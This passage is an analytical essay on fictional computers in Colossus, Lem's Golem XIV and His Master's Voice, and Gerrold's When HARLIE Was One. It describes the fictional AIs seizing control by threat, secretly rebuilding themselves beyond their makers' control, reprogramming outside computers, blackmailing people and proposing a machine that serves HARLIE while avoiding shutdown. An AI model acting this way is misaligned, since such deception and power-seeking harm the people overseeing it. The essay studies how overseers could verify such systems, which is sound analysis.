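The literal reading explains why Colossus becomes so capable, but people have to obey it because of deterrence. The President could have ignored the same demands from a brilliant computer with no missiles. Colossus also does little that the two governments hadn't already threatened to do. Both were prepared to kill millions of people in the other country to influence its leaders. The story makes that arrangement look worse by removing the leaders' ability to change their minds, which a perfectly credible threat would require.

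Fehlinger also notes that neither country could have prevented the disaster alone. If the Americans had cancelled Colossus, the Soviet Union would still have switched on Guardian, and American intelligence didn't know that Guardian existed. A treaty might have helped, but neither side could have proposed one without knowing about the other's computer.

### "Never!" and "Never?"

| | Novel (1966) | Film (1970) |
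|---|---|---|
| The missiles launched over the broken link | The computers destroy both, but the explosions kill thousands | One destroys a Soviet refinery and town |
| The punishment for sabotage | A warhead explodes in its silo, and a Soviet missile is sent to Los Angeles | Warheads explode in one American silo and one Soviet silo |
| The site for a larger computer | The Isle of Wight | Crete |
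| Forbin's answer at the end | "Never!", then "Never?" | "Never!" |

In the film's last scenes, the merged computers speak to the world as World Control. They offer a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and the peace of unburied dead. They promise to end war and greatly advance humanity if people obey. Colossus tells Forbin that in time he will come to love it.

Like Asimov's Machines, Colossus can make a serious case for its rule. Suppose there was a 1% chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 300 million people. Preventing it would save an average of three million lives a year, far more than the thousands that Colossus kills in the film. Fehlinger thinks that, by its own reckoning, Colossus has already saved many more people than it has killed. Colossus looks worse in the novel, since a missile that killed most of the people in Los Angeles would cancel out about a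 year of lives saved.

The calculation depends on Colossus continuing to protect people once it no longer needs them. Earlier in the film it tells Forbin that it needs some human skills, and adds, "This position may change." Forbin replies that people therefore live under the threat of extinction. Colossus answers that he will survive if he obeys, but Forbin has no way to make it keep its word.

Forbin is still defiant at the end of the film. In the novel he is so distressed by the deaths that he asks Colossus to kill him, and the question mark in the last line suggests that he may already be giving in. Even if he came to love Colossus, that wouldn't show that Colossus deserved it, because by then it would have spent years deciding what people heard, and it has already killed some of those who argued with it. In the film it orders every commercial television and radio station in the world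 to connect to its system by ten o'clock on Friday. During the broadcast, tourists listen at a viewpoint near the mountain, including a boy in a Colossus T-shirt.

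## Lem's “Golem XIV” and “His Master's Voice”

In "Golem XIV", by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the Pentagon builds a computer to plan its wars, but finds that it prefers philosophy and has no interest in war or America. It also has no interest in ruling anybody, unlike the computer in *Colossus*, which takes control of the American government's missiles because it wants to rule the world. For several years Golem XIV lectures to invited guests in Massachusetts, who can follow only what it simplifies for them.

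Lem wrote *Golem XIV* as a set of documents that a machine whose answers humans cannot check might leave behind, rather than as an ordinary story. The title page of a Polish edition, Lem's *Golem XIV* (2019), presents it as an Indiana University Press book of 2047, with a foreword by Irving T. Creve and an afterword by Richard Popp, two scientists who worked with the machine. A grumpy introduction by someone from the Pentagon, instructions for visitors and two of Golem's lectures come between them. The first lecture came out in 1973, according to Telltale Books' *Golem's Inaugural Lecture*, and the second in 1981, according to its page on *Lecture XLIII*. Both are available in English in Lem's *Imaginary Magnitude*.

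### The philosopher the Pentagon paid for

Creve's history starts in the 1980s, when a general proposes a single computer to plan all of America's military, political and economic strategy. Congress agrees, and a new board gets $19 billion in its first year. The early machines are fast, but they can't question their own programs, and Creve compares them to insects. The board solves this by letting computers develop computers. At night, when the federal network is mostly idle, it produces 65 generations of machine minds in barely a decade.

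The later machines need something more like an upbringing than a program. Their builders want them to be loyal but don't want to teach them a moral code that a clever machine could argue with. They therefore build in obedience the way evolution builds in the sex drive, as an urge that a mind can disapprove of but can't remove. Professor Eldon Patch warns that a clever enough machine will find a way around this urge. Officials ridicule him, and for a while the test results support them. A computer designed to study ethics resists every attempt to corrupt it, and Golem VI beats a staff of West Point's best graduates in a war game.

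But Patch warned about machines cleverer than these. People have strong urges too, yet some become monks or go on hunger strike. Even if many simple machines stay loyal, that is little evidence that the first machine able to think about its own loyalty will do the same.

The computer programme in Lem's “Golem XIV” costs $276 billion in all. In 2023 Golem XII refuses to work with a general after estimating his intelligence, then insults three members of a Senate commission, and the Pentagon takes it apart. Golem XIII never leaves the factory, because engineers find what they call a schizophrenic defect. Golem XIV takes nearly two years to set up. When the staff ask for its help with the annual plans for nuclear attack, it explains that it doesn't care about American supremacy, and it still refuses when threatened with dismantling. Another machine tells Congress that the best guarantee of peace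 is universal disarmament, and a general tries to assault it.

Throughout this race, Soviet scientists insist that their country is building no such machines. The CIA hears nothing to contradict them and concludes that the Soviet programme must be very secret. The absence of a programme would explain the lack of reports better, since secrets sometimes leak.

The Pentagon's last hope is Honest Annie, whose name is short for "annihilator". It accepts nine months of education, then cuts itself off and stops answering. The government suspects the machine's builders of sabotage. After a long public scandal, the Pentagon permanently lends both machines to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Golem talks to the scholars there. Annie's only exchanges are with Golem, and they are not in a human language.

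The change of owner makes Golem's answers much less dangerous, because a bad lecture only wastes a philosopher's afternoon, whereas a general who acts on a bad plan may lose a war. By the break-even rule, Golem is worth listening to even if it is probably wrong. The scholars at MIT still have a reason to be wary, since they have to take Golem's word and it has deceived people before. It rebuilt itself until its makers could no longer control it, and it told none of them. The Pentagon's introduction mentions this, but Creve's foreword does not. Golem later compared itself to Daedalus, who didn't tell the king holding him prisoner that feathers and wax could be made into wings.

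### A leviathan through the eye of a needle

The instructions warn visitors that Golem may change the topic, ignore a question or end a session without explanation. Indicators above the moderator's seat show how much power Golem is using and what fraction of it is taking part in the conversation, usually between a tenth and a hundredth. The instructions tell visitors to draw few conclusions from these readings, because Golem can say something profound while thinking mostly about something else.

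Most of what Golem says at MIT is unsuitable for the public. Some of it requires specialist training, and some of it nobody alive could understand. Golem simplifies the rest. It compares talking to people with getting a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which is possible if the leviathan is small enough, "but then the leviathan looks like a flea". It also imitates emotions it doesn't have, because this helps people understand it, and it chose its grand, preacherly style for similar reasons.

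Anyone who knows both languages can check an ordinary translation against the original, but here only Golem knows the original. A teacher who tells children that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle has simplified, and one who tells them that the sun goes round the Earth has made a mistake, but the children can't tell which is which. Golem's listeners can't tell its simplifications from its mistakes either, or know whether it has left something out on purpose.

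Golem says that it speaks more technically to groups who all work in one field. A biologist who had heard it explain evolution to biologists and then to philosophers could list what it had omitted or distorted for the philosophers. Nobody at MIT seems to try this obvious partial check. The list would show how much Golem distorts when a listener is able to notice, but it would be weaker evidence about subjects that Golem can't explain to anyone, where it has to simplify more.

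Creve also reports that Golem has several times predicted, with uncanny accuracy, what young and unknown scientists would achieve. After a brief chat, it told one 22-year-old that he would "become a computer", which apparently meant that he would be somebody. Anyone can check such predictions, but they may help bring about the success, because a student singled out by Golem will probably find a job easily. For a fair test, Golem's hosts would have to write the predictions down and hide them for twenty years from the students and anyone who might hire them.

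### The first lecture

The first lecture is an unflattering account of human beings. Golem regards intelligence as a remedy for lost instincts. Animals inherit instructions for what to do, but humans lost many of theirs and would have died out if they hadn't learned to work things out for themselves. In its account, humans replaced the missing instructions with customs and religions, which worked best while people believed that spirits or gods had supplied them.

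Golem next argues that a body only has to be good enough to pass on the genetic code, since whatever copies the code survives. Golem concludes that life has been getting worse since it began. An alga lives directly on sunlight, while an eagle lives on mice, which live on plants. The eagle is more complicated, but Golem thinks people are wrong to call that progress.

Finally, Golem predicts that within a century people will learn to write the code for themselves and will have to choose between two paths. They can accept the fruits of a higher intelligence's knowledge, but not the knowledge itself, because it won't fit into human heads. They would then be its wards, like children who never grow up. Or they can rebuild their own minds until they are no longer human. If they refuse both, they will stagnate and be aware of it.

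In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem writes that he shares many of Golem's views on the accidental origin of humanity, though Golem expresses them with more pathos. He rejects Golem's view that people could do without their emotions and the morality of the Gospels.

Golem tells its audience to check what it says about evolution, and a listener could begin to do so without much equipment. It praises photosynthesis as a process in which every particle of light counts. That is fair for the first step, since under good conditions a leaf uses nearly all the light it absorbs. But over a season, crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on them, while an ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight it receives into electricity. Golem also says that the genetic thread of a mammal is a thousand times longer than an amoeba's. Some amoebas seem to have many times more DNA than a human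 cell, although biologists dispute the exact figures. Linguists regard Golem's claim that Eskimos have a thousand names for snow and ice as a legend.

Lem presumably made these mistakes by accident, but within the story they are Golem's. The one about snow hardly matters. The one about the amoeba matters more, because Golem uses the length of the thread as evidence that bodies have become wastefully complicated, and an amoeba isn't complicated. Golem could reply that it was simplifying, but a listener should still trust the rest of the lecture a little less, since these are among the few claims anyone in the room could look up.

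The part about the future has no such checks. Golem admits that it couldn't fit the proofs into human language and therefore "spoke categorically". It then says that people are wrong to expect a struggle with thinking machines, and that a machine they tried to smash wouldn't even defend itself. Claims that a danger is absent are the hardest kind to check, and this one comes from the machine that people fear. The only direct test is to attack Golem, which would be dangerous if the claim were false.

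### The second lecture, and then nothing

Six years after moving to MIT, Golem gives a lecture about itself. It says that it is nobody, and that thinking doesn't need a person to do it, contrary to what people assume. Somebody absorbed in a problem forgets himself, and Golem says it is always in a similar state. It can put on a personality, but finds that this narrows its mind. It has no love and doesn't want any, because it regards love as one of the controls evolution uses to make animals do what the genetic code requires.

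Most of the lecture describes how minds grow. Golem compares a growing mind to a balloon rising through layers of cloud. Each layer is a "zone of silence", where the old way of thinking has stopped working and the new one hasn't started. Some minds come out much stronger and others fall apart inside, and no mind can know in advance which will happen to it. Golem entered its first zone with an alarm meant to revive it if things went wrong, and realised afterwards that the alarm couldn't have worked. It says that Golem XIII took a different route, went higher and got stuck, and that the engineers mistook this for a defect. Honest Annie got through and went on to the next zone.

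By Golem's account, three minds have attempted the first zone and two have succeeded. Laplace's rule would give the next mind a 3/5 chance. But the barriers differ, and Golem says a mind that has passed two or three may wrongly expect to pass the rest.

A few of these claims concern things that people can observe. Golem says that Annie no longer needs electricity because it can release nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. Experts can confirm that Annie runs without a power supply, which they had already noticed, but they can't confirm Golem's explanation, especially as Annie supposedly uses up all the energy and leaves no radiation to detect.

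Golem can only guess about minds further up. A mind twelve zones up would need an ocean to cool it, and one eighteen zones up would melt the continents, so such minds have to move into space. The greatest may turn themselves into something like stars and try to leave the universe through black holes. Golem suggests that some of the violent events astronomers see are side effects of this. It also says that the more advanced a mind is, the harder its works are to tell from nature. Its theory therefore predicts that astronomers will find no sign of intelligence in the sky.

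The lecture also includes an argument that listeners can follow in full. Golem imagines a child asking why it doesn't help humanity. It replies that if it filled the solar system with particles that absorbed every nuclear explosion, people would go back to older weapons. If it got rid of guns as well, they could release microscopic particles that damaged a nation's genes unnoticed and did their harm generations later. To prevent that, Golem would have to stop genetic medicine, and eventually all science.

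This shows that no ban on weapons would end war, but it doesn't show that a ban would do no good. A war without nuclear weapons would probably kill far fewer people, so the absorbing particles might still save hundreds of millions of lives. Golem could have answered that the fear of nuclear weapons prevents wars, but it doesn't make that argument, and the child isn't there to object.

Many people dislike Golem. Somebody in the Pentagon once ordered soldiers to dismantle it, but the guards wouldn't let them in, and bombers have attacked several people connected with the affair. Some churches say that Golem is Satan. One group of scholars maintains that it doesn't exist and that MIT's programmers write the lectures. Golem refuses to prove them wrong because, it says, they could explain away even a miracle. The sceptics could easily test their theory by asking Golem to factor a number too long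 for any other computer, then multiplying the factors together to check the answer. A correct answer would refute the theory, but it wouldn't show that anything in the lectures was true.

Golem says in this lecture that it is going to leave. It explains that when the gap between two minds is wide enough, the stronger can't tell the weaker anything that really matters to it, and that seeing how much it destroys by simplifying makes it inclined to say nothing. Golem then falls silent. The book comes out eighteen years late and unfinished. Creve is dead, and the third part, which was to contain Golem's views on the world, is missing.

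Creve had tried to get that part by giving Golem a list of yes-or-no questions. Short answers leave less room for distortion, but they contain no reasoning to check. Some questions also have no correct yes-or-no answer. A physicist in 1850 who asked "Is light a wave?" would have been misled by either answer.

The lectures and the foreword suggest several explanations for the silence. Golem may have passed through another zone, or it may have got stuck in one and fallen apart. It may have lost interest, since Lem has Popp say that it never cared about people and knew that it could learn nothing essential from them. It may have broken down, or somebody may have sabotaged it, which was the government's first theory about Annie. All of these would produce the same silence. Even measuring Golem's power use wouldn't show whether it was dead or had moved one zone higher, because by its own account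 a machine in that zone uses no electricity either.

Creve attended the same sessions as Popp but disagreed with him, and thought that people interested Golem greatly. He admitted that he was personally attached to the machine, which may have affected his judgement. Golem itself thinks that people understand another kind of creature only as far as they can treat it as human.

### Frog Eggs

Lem had already written a novel about that problem. *His Master's Voice* came out in Polish in 1968 and, according to All The Tropes' *His Master's Voice*, in Michael Kandel's English translation in 1983. It is the fictional memoir of Peter Hogarth, a mathematician who joins a secret American project to decipher a message from space. Risingshadow's *His Master's Voice* gives the staff as 2,500 scientists, working at an isolated site in the Nevada desert where the Pentagon can watch them. Lem.pl's *Lem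 at Amazon* reproduces the passage in which Hogarth arrives and feels like an actor playing a scientist in a bad film.

The message in *His Master's Voice* arrives as a stream of neutrinos, particles that almost always pass straight through the Earth. It is discovered by accident, when a dealer sells recordings of the stream as random numbers and a customer complains that the second batch repeats the first. The repetition means the stream isn't random, but a repeating signal can have a natural source. In 1967 astronomers in Cambridge picked up radio pulses that repeated every 1.3 seconds and briefly wondered whether they came from aliens, before realising that they had found a new kind of star.

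The scientists in Nevada treat a small fragment of the signal as a chemical recipe and produce a slimy substance that gets its energy from nuclear reactions. One group calls it Frog Eggs and another Lord of the Flies. The builders in *A for Andromeda* knew they had read their instructions correctly because the computer worked, but nobody knows what Frog Eggs is supposed to do. It may be what the senders described, part of it, or the result of a misreading.

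Hogarth proves that the signal, in its mathematical form, describes something closed, roughly an object or a process that leads back to itself. This is one of the project's firmest results, but it doesn't reveal what the object or process is, much as someone who knows no Polish can hear that a Polish song has a chorus without understanding the words.

The stream also has an effect that doesn't depend on its message. According to EBSCO, the biologist Romney discovers that certain large molecules, of the kind living things are made from, seem to resist decay better when scientists concentrate the stream on them. This leads Hogarth to theorize that the senders are benevolent and have been encouraging life throughout the universe, perhaps for aeons, and he never really gives up the idea. Another laboratory could repeat Romney's experiment, but it couldn't test whether the senders are benevolent,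 because something can help life without anyone intending it, as sunlight does.

### Two men hide a bomb

Donald Prothero, a physicist, then finds that Frog Eggs could in theory move the energy of a nuclear explosion to a distant place at the speed of light. He tells Hogarth, and they call it the TX effect. A country that mastered it could destroy its enemy's missiles without warning and without launching any of its own. Neither superpower could then count on being able to retaliate, so each would have a strong reason to strike first.

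Hogarth and Prothero tell nobody about the effect and study it in secret to find out whether it could become a weapon. Hiding it is at first the better choice under the break-even rule. If hiding a real weapon does 999 times as much good as hiding a false alarm does harm, hiding it is better whenever the chance that the weapon works is above 0.1%.

Hiding the effect could give the two men some time, but probably not much, because many other people in Nevada are studying the same substance. If 100 of them each have a 1% chance of noticing the effect in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That person might go straight to the Pentagon. Hogarth also learns later that the government has a second team working on the same signal, and he could not have watched or persuaded its members.

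If the secret tests succeed, they will turn Hogarth and Prothero's worrying idea into a proven design for the worst weapon in the world, with notes, in a place full of security officers. Testing is still reasonable, because the two men can't decide what to do without knowing whether the danger is real. But before they start, they need a plan for what to do if the tests succeed, and it is hard to think of a good one. They can destroy their notes, but the next person to run the tests on Frog Eggs would get the same result.

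They eventually find that the more energy they try to send, the less accurately they can place it. A tiny explosion would occur roughly where they aimed it, but one big enough to destroy a city might occur almost anywhere, including in their own country. This makes the effect useless as a weapon, so they stop hiding it.

Hogarth suspects that the senders may have foreseen this danger and written the message so that people who weren't ready for it couldn't turn it into a weapon. This fits his theory that the senders are benevolent, but an ordinary law of nature would have produced the same result. Quantum physics has many trade-offs in which gaining precision in one quantity means losing it in another, and nobody had to put those there to protect anyone. Hogarth deserves some credit for keeping the secret while the danger looked real, but not much for the outcome. It would have been the same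 if he had told the Pentagon on the first day, except that the Pentagon would have spent money on research.

### Everyone's own message

Hogarth's main argument is that the scientists read their own ideas into the signal. He starts from a telegram saying that a grandmother has died and the funeral is on Wednesday. Translators can put it into any human language because all peoples have grandmothers, deaths and some way of dealing with the dead. Creatures that reproduced by dividing in two would have no grandmothers, so they couldn't understand the telegram even with a perfect dictionary. The scientists are in the same position with the signal, and they have no dictionary.

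The people studying the signal in *His Master's Voice* draw on their own experience to fill the gaps in their understanding. The chemists find a recipe and the military hopes for a weapon. Hogarth compares the signal to the inkblots that psychologists show to patients, who see angels or monsters in them and reveal only what was already in their heads. The Modern Novel's review of *Głos Pana (His Master's Voice)* mentions biochemical instructions and instructions for war among the rival readings, and concludes that the signal has no single rational solution. Towards the end of the novel, a visiting astrophysicist proposes that the signal is natural and had no sender.

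SFcrowsnest's article *His Master's Voice* goes further than Hogarth's evidence allows when it describes every reading of the message as a mirror of the readers. Frog Eggs is a real substance, and it surprised the chemists in ways an inkblot can't surprise a patient. Hogarth's proof about the signal's form doesn't depend on his temperament, since any mathematician could check it. Projection seems to explain what people say about the senders' purpose much better than it explains what they find in the laboratory.

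The project could also have measured how much its scientists were reading their own ideas into the signal. It could have secretly given half the teams a false signal with the same length and general statistics but no message. If those teams had also produced recipes and theories of benevolence, the readings of the real signal would have been very weak evidence of what it contained. If they had found nothing while the others found Frog Eggs, the case for a real recipe would have been much stronger. Medical researchers use dummy pills for the same reason. The project had 2,500 scientists, easily enough for such a test.

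Hogarth knows that his own rule applies to him. He starts his memoir with an unflattering analysis of his character, but still believes that the senders were kind, an idea that is at least as much his own invention as the weapon was the Pentagon's. Readers have only his word for how silly the other theories were. Hayles (1986), in *Space for Writing*, finds that interpretation keeps contaminating judgement in the novel, so Hogarth can never reach a final conclusion. She connects this with a division in Lem himself, who aimed for clear, reasoned verdicts in his critical essays but planned his fiction so little that he felt he didn't know what would happen next.

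### The limits of knowledge

Few writers on these books treat them as warnings about computers. All The Tropes describes *His Master's Voice* as a novel about scientific analysis in which biases and petty dislikes mislead the characters. Oramus (2019), in *The Two Cultures Revisited. Stanisław Lem's His Master's Voice*, compares it with C. P. Snow's 1959 lecture on the gap between scientists and literary people, and discusses a culture in which technology matters more than science or art. The Nevada project fits that reading because the government is paying for something it can use, not for understanding. Krupecka (2006), in *Ustanowić wartości*, reads Hogarth's life as a journey towards values of his own, in stages that follow the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche. This reading accounts for the opening confessions, which have little to do with neutrinos.

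The most common view is that Lem is writing about the limits of human knowledge, and it fits both books well. In *His Master's Voice*, no machine does any important thinking, and the scientists fail to understand the message from space. Golem's first lecture is about people. In the second, it says that it too has limits and may be as far below other minds as people are below it.

Golem's argument for these limits is weaker than it sounds. It compares a mind to a flat creature travelling over a globe, who never comes to an edge and so might never learn that the surface is finite. Golem says that only an observer above the surface can see this, and that people should therefore trust it about where human thought ends. But the flat creature could find out by itself. If it went from the north pole to the equator, a quarter of the way round the equator and back to the pole, it would have drawn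 a triangle whose angles add up to 270 degrees, instead of the 180 they would on a flat surface. From that and the lengths of the sides, it could work out the size of the globe. People have found some of their own limits in much the same way, without help from a higher intelligence, as Turing did in his 1936 proof about programs that may never stop.

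## “When HARLIE Was One”: a board votes on plans it cannot read

Golem's guests at MIT can argue about its lectures for years because nobody has to act on them. In David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), a company's directors have to vote on a computer's plans for a larger computer. The plans are far too long for any director to read. If the directors reject them, they will probably switch off the computer that wrote them.

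Gerrold, who also wrote the *Star Trek* episode "The Trouble with Tribbles", built the novel from four stories that appeared in *Galaxy* between 1969 and 1972. It was nominated for the Hugo and Nebula awards. In 1988 he published a revised version, "Release 2.0", which BenBella Books later reissued. According to *Book Review*, a long critical essay, much of the dialogue is new and Gerrold's preface advises readers to avoid the original. May (1994), in *Brunner vs. Gerrold on "worms" and "viruses"*, recalls that the revision also updated the science and technology. A reader commenting on Goodreads' *When H.A.R.L.I.E. Was One* says that the ending changed too, but that reader knew only the original.

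### A computer that has to pay its way

HARLIE, short for Human Analogue Robot, Life Input Equivalents, is the first self-aware computer and can write its own programs. David Auberson, a psychologist, is its mentor, and Don Handley is the project's design engineer. At the start of the story, they are trying to learn why HARLIE keeps lapsing into strange poetry. It turns out to be distorting its own senses, as a person might with drugs, to understand irrational human beings. It then asks Auberson what human beings are for, and he has no answer.

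The company has spent a fortune on HARLIE and made no profit from it. Carl Elzer, the newest director, suggests switching it off and selling the parts. He and the chairman, Dorne, tell Auberson to prove that HARLIE can make money, but they have already made up their minds (Novotny, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, 2019).

Meanwhile, Auberson discovers that HARLIE has been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them. It has also been matchmaking between him and Dorne's secretary, Annie Stimson, so obviously that it seems to want him to notice. It has been writing secretly to Stanley Kroft, the scientist whose "hyper-state" process made HARLIE possible. A blog review, *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold* (2019), points out that HARLIE has to support itself, but when it finds a way to do so by controlling other computers, people are frightened and want to switch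 it off for that instead.

To meet the demand for a profit, HARLIE prints 180,000 feet of specifications for a Graphic Omniscient Device, or G.O.D., with minute details of how to carry out the project. The new machine would give HARLIE access to all knowledge, so that it could solve every human problem. Like the brains that designed Asimov's Machines, HARLIE is designing a machine more powerful than itself.

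### Thirty-four miles of paper

Computer printers of the time usually printed six lines to the inch, or 72 to the foot. At that spacing, 180,000 feet of paper would stretch about 34 miles and hold 12.96 million lines. An engineer who spent five seconds reading each line would need 18,000 hours, or nine years at 2,000 working hours a year. Checking a line would usually take longer than five seconds, and at a minute a line the job would take 108 years.

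The board meets for four days. A director who read for eight hours a day would get through 320 feet of the plans, or less than 0.2% of them.

A hundred engineers could read the whole design in about 23 working days, a reasonable delay before building such an expensive machine. But each would know only 1% of the design, and a mistake might lie in how the parts fit together. A hundred parts form 4,950 pairs or 161,700 sets of three. If each engineer examined one set of three a day, the team would need about six and a half years to check them all.

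Spot checks take much less work. Handley's engineers could thoroughly examine 1,000 lines chosen at random. If 0.3% of the lines were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence that the error rate was below 0.3%, but 0.3% of these plans is still about 39,000 lines.

Spot checks are good at finding mistakes scattered through a document, such as typing errors, but much worse at finding a single decisive passage. If the G.O.D. had a purpose the company wouldn't approve of, and it depended on 100 particular lines, a sample of 1,000 lines would have less than a 1% chance of including any of them. An engineer who read one of those lines might see nothing wrong with it, because it could be good engineering. The engineers would also need to choose their lines with dice or something like them rather than a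 computer, since HARLIE has already shown that it can reprogram other people's computers.

### What the directors have to go on

It is hard to judge the G.O.D. by HARLIE's track record. HARLIE's earlier outputs include poems, philosophical conversations, a successful romance and the programs it put into other computers, none of which is a design for a machine. The programs are the best evidence that the G.O.D. would work, because they show real technical skill. But HARLIE wrote them without permission, so they are also evidence that it acts without its owners' knowledge.

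Auberson argues for the plans. In the revised version, he tells the directors that the G.O.D. will solve the world's problems with absolute certainty and manage their business from day to day. *Book Review* compares this promise with Laplace's idea of a mind that could calculate the whole future from the position of every particle. The directors have good reason to discount his claims. Nobody has built the machine, and Auberson is a psychologist who can't check the engineering. He also regards HARLIE almost as a son, and HARLIE has just helped him find a girlfriend.

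They are also afraid of losing money, which can push them either way. Suppose HARLIE has cost $100 million and its parts would sell for $10 million, while the G.O.D. would cost another $200 million and bring in $1 billion if it worked. The first $100 million is gone whatever they decide. Rejecting the plans brings in $10 million, so approval is worthwhile only if the G.O.D. has more than a 21% chance of working. A director who counts the original $100 million against rejection but not against approval will see rejection as a $90 million loss and vote yes at anything above 11%. Elzer avoids this mistake because he is willing to write off what the company has already spent.

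In the end Kroft, who turns out to be a major shareholder, bullies the board into accepting the plans. He probably understands how HARLIE works better than the directors do, so his support should count for something. But he invented the process that HARLIE depends on, and HARLIE has been writing to him in secret, so the directors may just be hearing HARLIE's opinion repeated by someone who looks independent.

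Bullying also wastes whatever judgement the other directors have. If a board had eleven members, each with an independent 60% chance of judging the plans correctly, the majority would be right about 75% of the time. If the other ten voted with Kroft, the board would be right only as often as he was.

### A proposal that keeps its author running

HARLIE's plans are much weaker evidence because its survival depends on the vote. Suppose the directors start with a 50% chance that HARLIE knows how to build something that would benefit the company. If it does, it will certainly submit plans. If it doesn't, and has nothing to lose by admitting it, there might be only a 10% chance that it would submit impressive plans anyway. Receiving such plans would raise the directors' confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%.

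But a computer that expects its owners to switch it off has a strong reason to submit something impressive. If the threat increases that 10% chance to 90%, receiving the plans raises the directors' confidence only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 53%. The directors' threat ensured that HARLIE would submit a proposal, but it also made the proposal nearly worthless as evidence.

The board could have repaired some of the damage by promising to keep HARLIE running for ten years, whatever it decided about the G.O.D. This would have cost the company the upkeep and the money from selling HARLIE's parts. HARLIE would also have had to believe the promise, which would have been difficult because Elzer and Dorne did want to switch it off. And the promise would have removed only HARLIE's fear, so HARLIE would still have wanted the knowledge that the new machine would bring it.

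Companies face a similar problem when a contractor recommends more work for itself. They can ask a rival firm for a second opinion, but HARLIE has no rival. The directors also can't rely on its conscience. Worlds Without End's *When Harlie Was One* describes it as having ethics but, by its own admission, no morals. In the revised version of the novel, it uses blackmail, which makes Auberson angry. A computer willing to blackmail people would probably be willing to exaggerate the benefits of its own plans.

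### Whom the new machine will serve

Auberson expects the G.O.D. to save humanity. It emerges only after the vote that the machine will be useful mainly to HARLIE, who has been manipulating events all along. That makes some of HARLIE's earlier behaviour look less innocent. The romance may have been a kindness, but it also gave HARLIE a grateful advocate, and the letters gave it a friend with enough shares to frighten the board.

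HARLIE benefits most from the proposal partly because the G.O.D. would give HARLIE access to all knowledge, and everyone else would depend on what HARLIE chose to do with it. *Book Review* argues that HARLIE claims to want to serve people but really wants "the power to choose what services shall be provided". HARLIE could still do a great deal of good with that power, but nobody could make it continue. The same essay notes that only HARLIE realises the change will make it as remote from people as God is, and that HARLIE doesn't like the idea of losing the few relationships it has.

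The directors didn't need to understand the specifications to find this out. They could have asked, "What could we do with this machine if HARLIE were switched off?" If the answer was "nothing", they would have known that the machine was for HARLIE. If HARLIE replied that people could use it without him, the company could have built a small part of it and let its own staff try it with HARLIE disconnected. HARLIE might have designed a small part that passed and a complete machine that didn't, so the company would have had to repeat the test as the G.O.D. grew and release the money in stages.

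Elzer reasonably asks whether HARLIE is sane, but the answer wouldn't have helped the board much, because a sane computer might still put its own interests first.

### Critics on the computer and the people

SF Encyclopedia calls the novel enjoyable but technologically unsophisticated. Theodore Sturgeon, reviewing it in *Galaxy*, was more impressed by its social and psychological insight. The 2019 blog review says that most of the book is discussion, which may exasperate some readers, but considers it one of Gerrold's stronger novels. One Goodreads reader complains that the climax is a four-day board meeting and that the ending spoiled any liking for HARLIE by suggesting that it was never what it had seemed.

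Another reader there thinks that every interpretation of HARLIE's behaviour turns out to be wrong, and that Auberson only imagines he is dealing with it as an equal. This fits the plot well, since Auberson talks to HARLIE more than anyone else does yet misjudges the most important thing it ever asks for. Their long conversations taught him a lot about how HARLIE talks, but HARLIE chose what to tell him.

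Critics disagree about the directors. Eden (2022), in another *Book Review*, counts both the "corporate shenanigans" that hold up HARLIE's development and the blackmailing computer as the stuff of nightmares. The longer essay criticizes Gerrold's portrayal of Elzer as a cheap villain, but calls Elzer's suspicion of HARLIE "more than warranted", though he holds it for the wrong reasons. The critic was relieved that at least one character raised a serious objection, even if it was only about money.

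The essay has the better case, but an objection about money offers limited protection. If HARLIE had shown that the G.O.D. would be hugely profitable, Elzer would have had few objections left, even though the machine could still have put HARLIE's interests first.

Annie might have made a better sceptic. She works for the chairman and is in love with HARLIE's chief defender, so both sides might have listened to her. In the revised version she turns white as Auberson describes the G.O.D. to the board. *Book Review* expected her to take him aside afterwards and suggest that HARLIE might be a megalomaniac, but she never does. Eden, who finds her little more than a fantasy girlfriend, would have loved to see her double-cross Auberson.

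Auberson shrugs off the discovery about the G.O.D. The essay finds this odd, because he had recently been deeply depressed at the thought of HARLIE's death, and the change will take HARLIE away from him almost as completely. The company has approved the new machine but presumably has not started building it, so another vote could still stop it. Auberson instead reflects that humanity might need to find a "new game".

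## Sheckley and Adams: answers nobody can use

HARLIE's directors couldn't trust their computer, but one good question might have told them whom its new machine would serve. In Robert Sheckley's and Douglas Adams's comedies, the computers are reliable, but nobody can think of a good question to ask them.

### Purple and life

Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953) describes a machine called Answerer that knows everything. A race that also knew everything built it as a service to less sophisticated races, then disappeared. Answerer waits alone on its planet, eager to help, but it can answer only valid questions. Its builders did not allow it to work out what a visitor really wants to know when the question rests on a false assumption.

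The first visitor is Lek, who is big enough to stride from star to star and pick Answerer up in his hand. Since the dawn of time, he and his kind have been gathering a substance called purple into a huge mound. None of them knows why, so he asks for the real meaning of this work. Answerer replies, "Your question is without meaning." It knows what purple is and what the mound is for, but the explanation is part of a larger one that Lek hasn't asked for. Lek laughs scornfully and leaves.

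Two men from Earth do no better. Lingman, an old biologist with a failing heart, has spent his life tracing legends of the machine, and he brings a young physicist called Morran. Lingman asks, "What is life?" Answerer says that the question is meaningless, because what he calls life is only part of something and makes no sense without the whole. Lingman asks what life is a part of. Answerer can't reply to that either, because Lingman is still thinking of life from his own limited point of view. When Morran tells it to answer in its own terms, it says that it can only answer questions. They try for hours. Finally Lingman sits down against a wall, closes his eyes and apparently dies.

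Lingman compares their questions to asking why someone was born under Scorpio in conjunction with Saturn. He says he couldn't answer that in terms of the zodiac, "because the zodiac has nothing to do with it". But this answer is helpful, because anyone who believed it could stop reading horoscopes. Morran's comparison is an archer who knows no science and asks a physicist why he can't shoot an arrow into the sun. Lingman thinks the physicist wouldn't try to explain, but the physicist could say that the arrow is much too slow. A fast arrow flies at about 60 metres a second, and it would need about 11,200 just to leave the Earth, even without air resistance.

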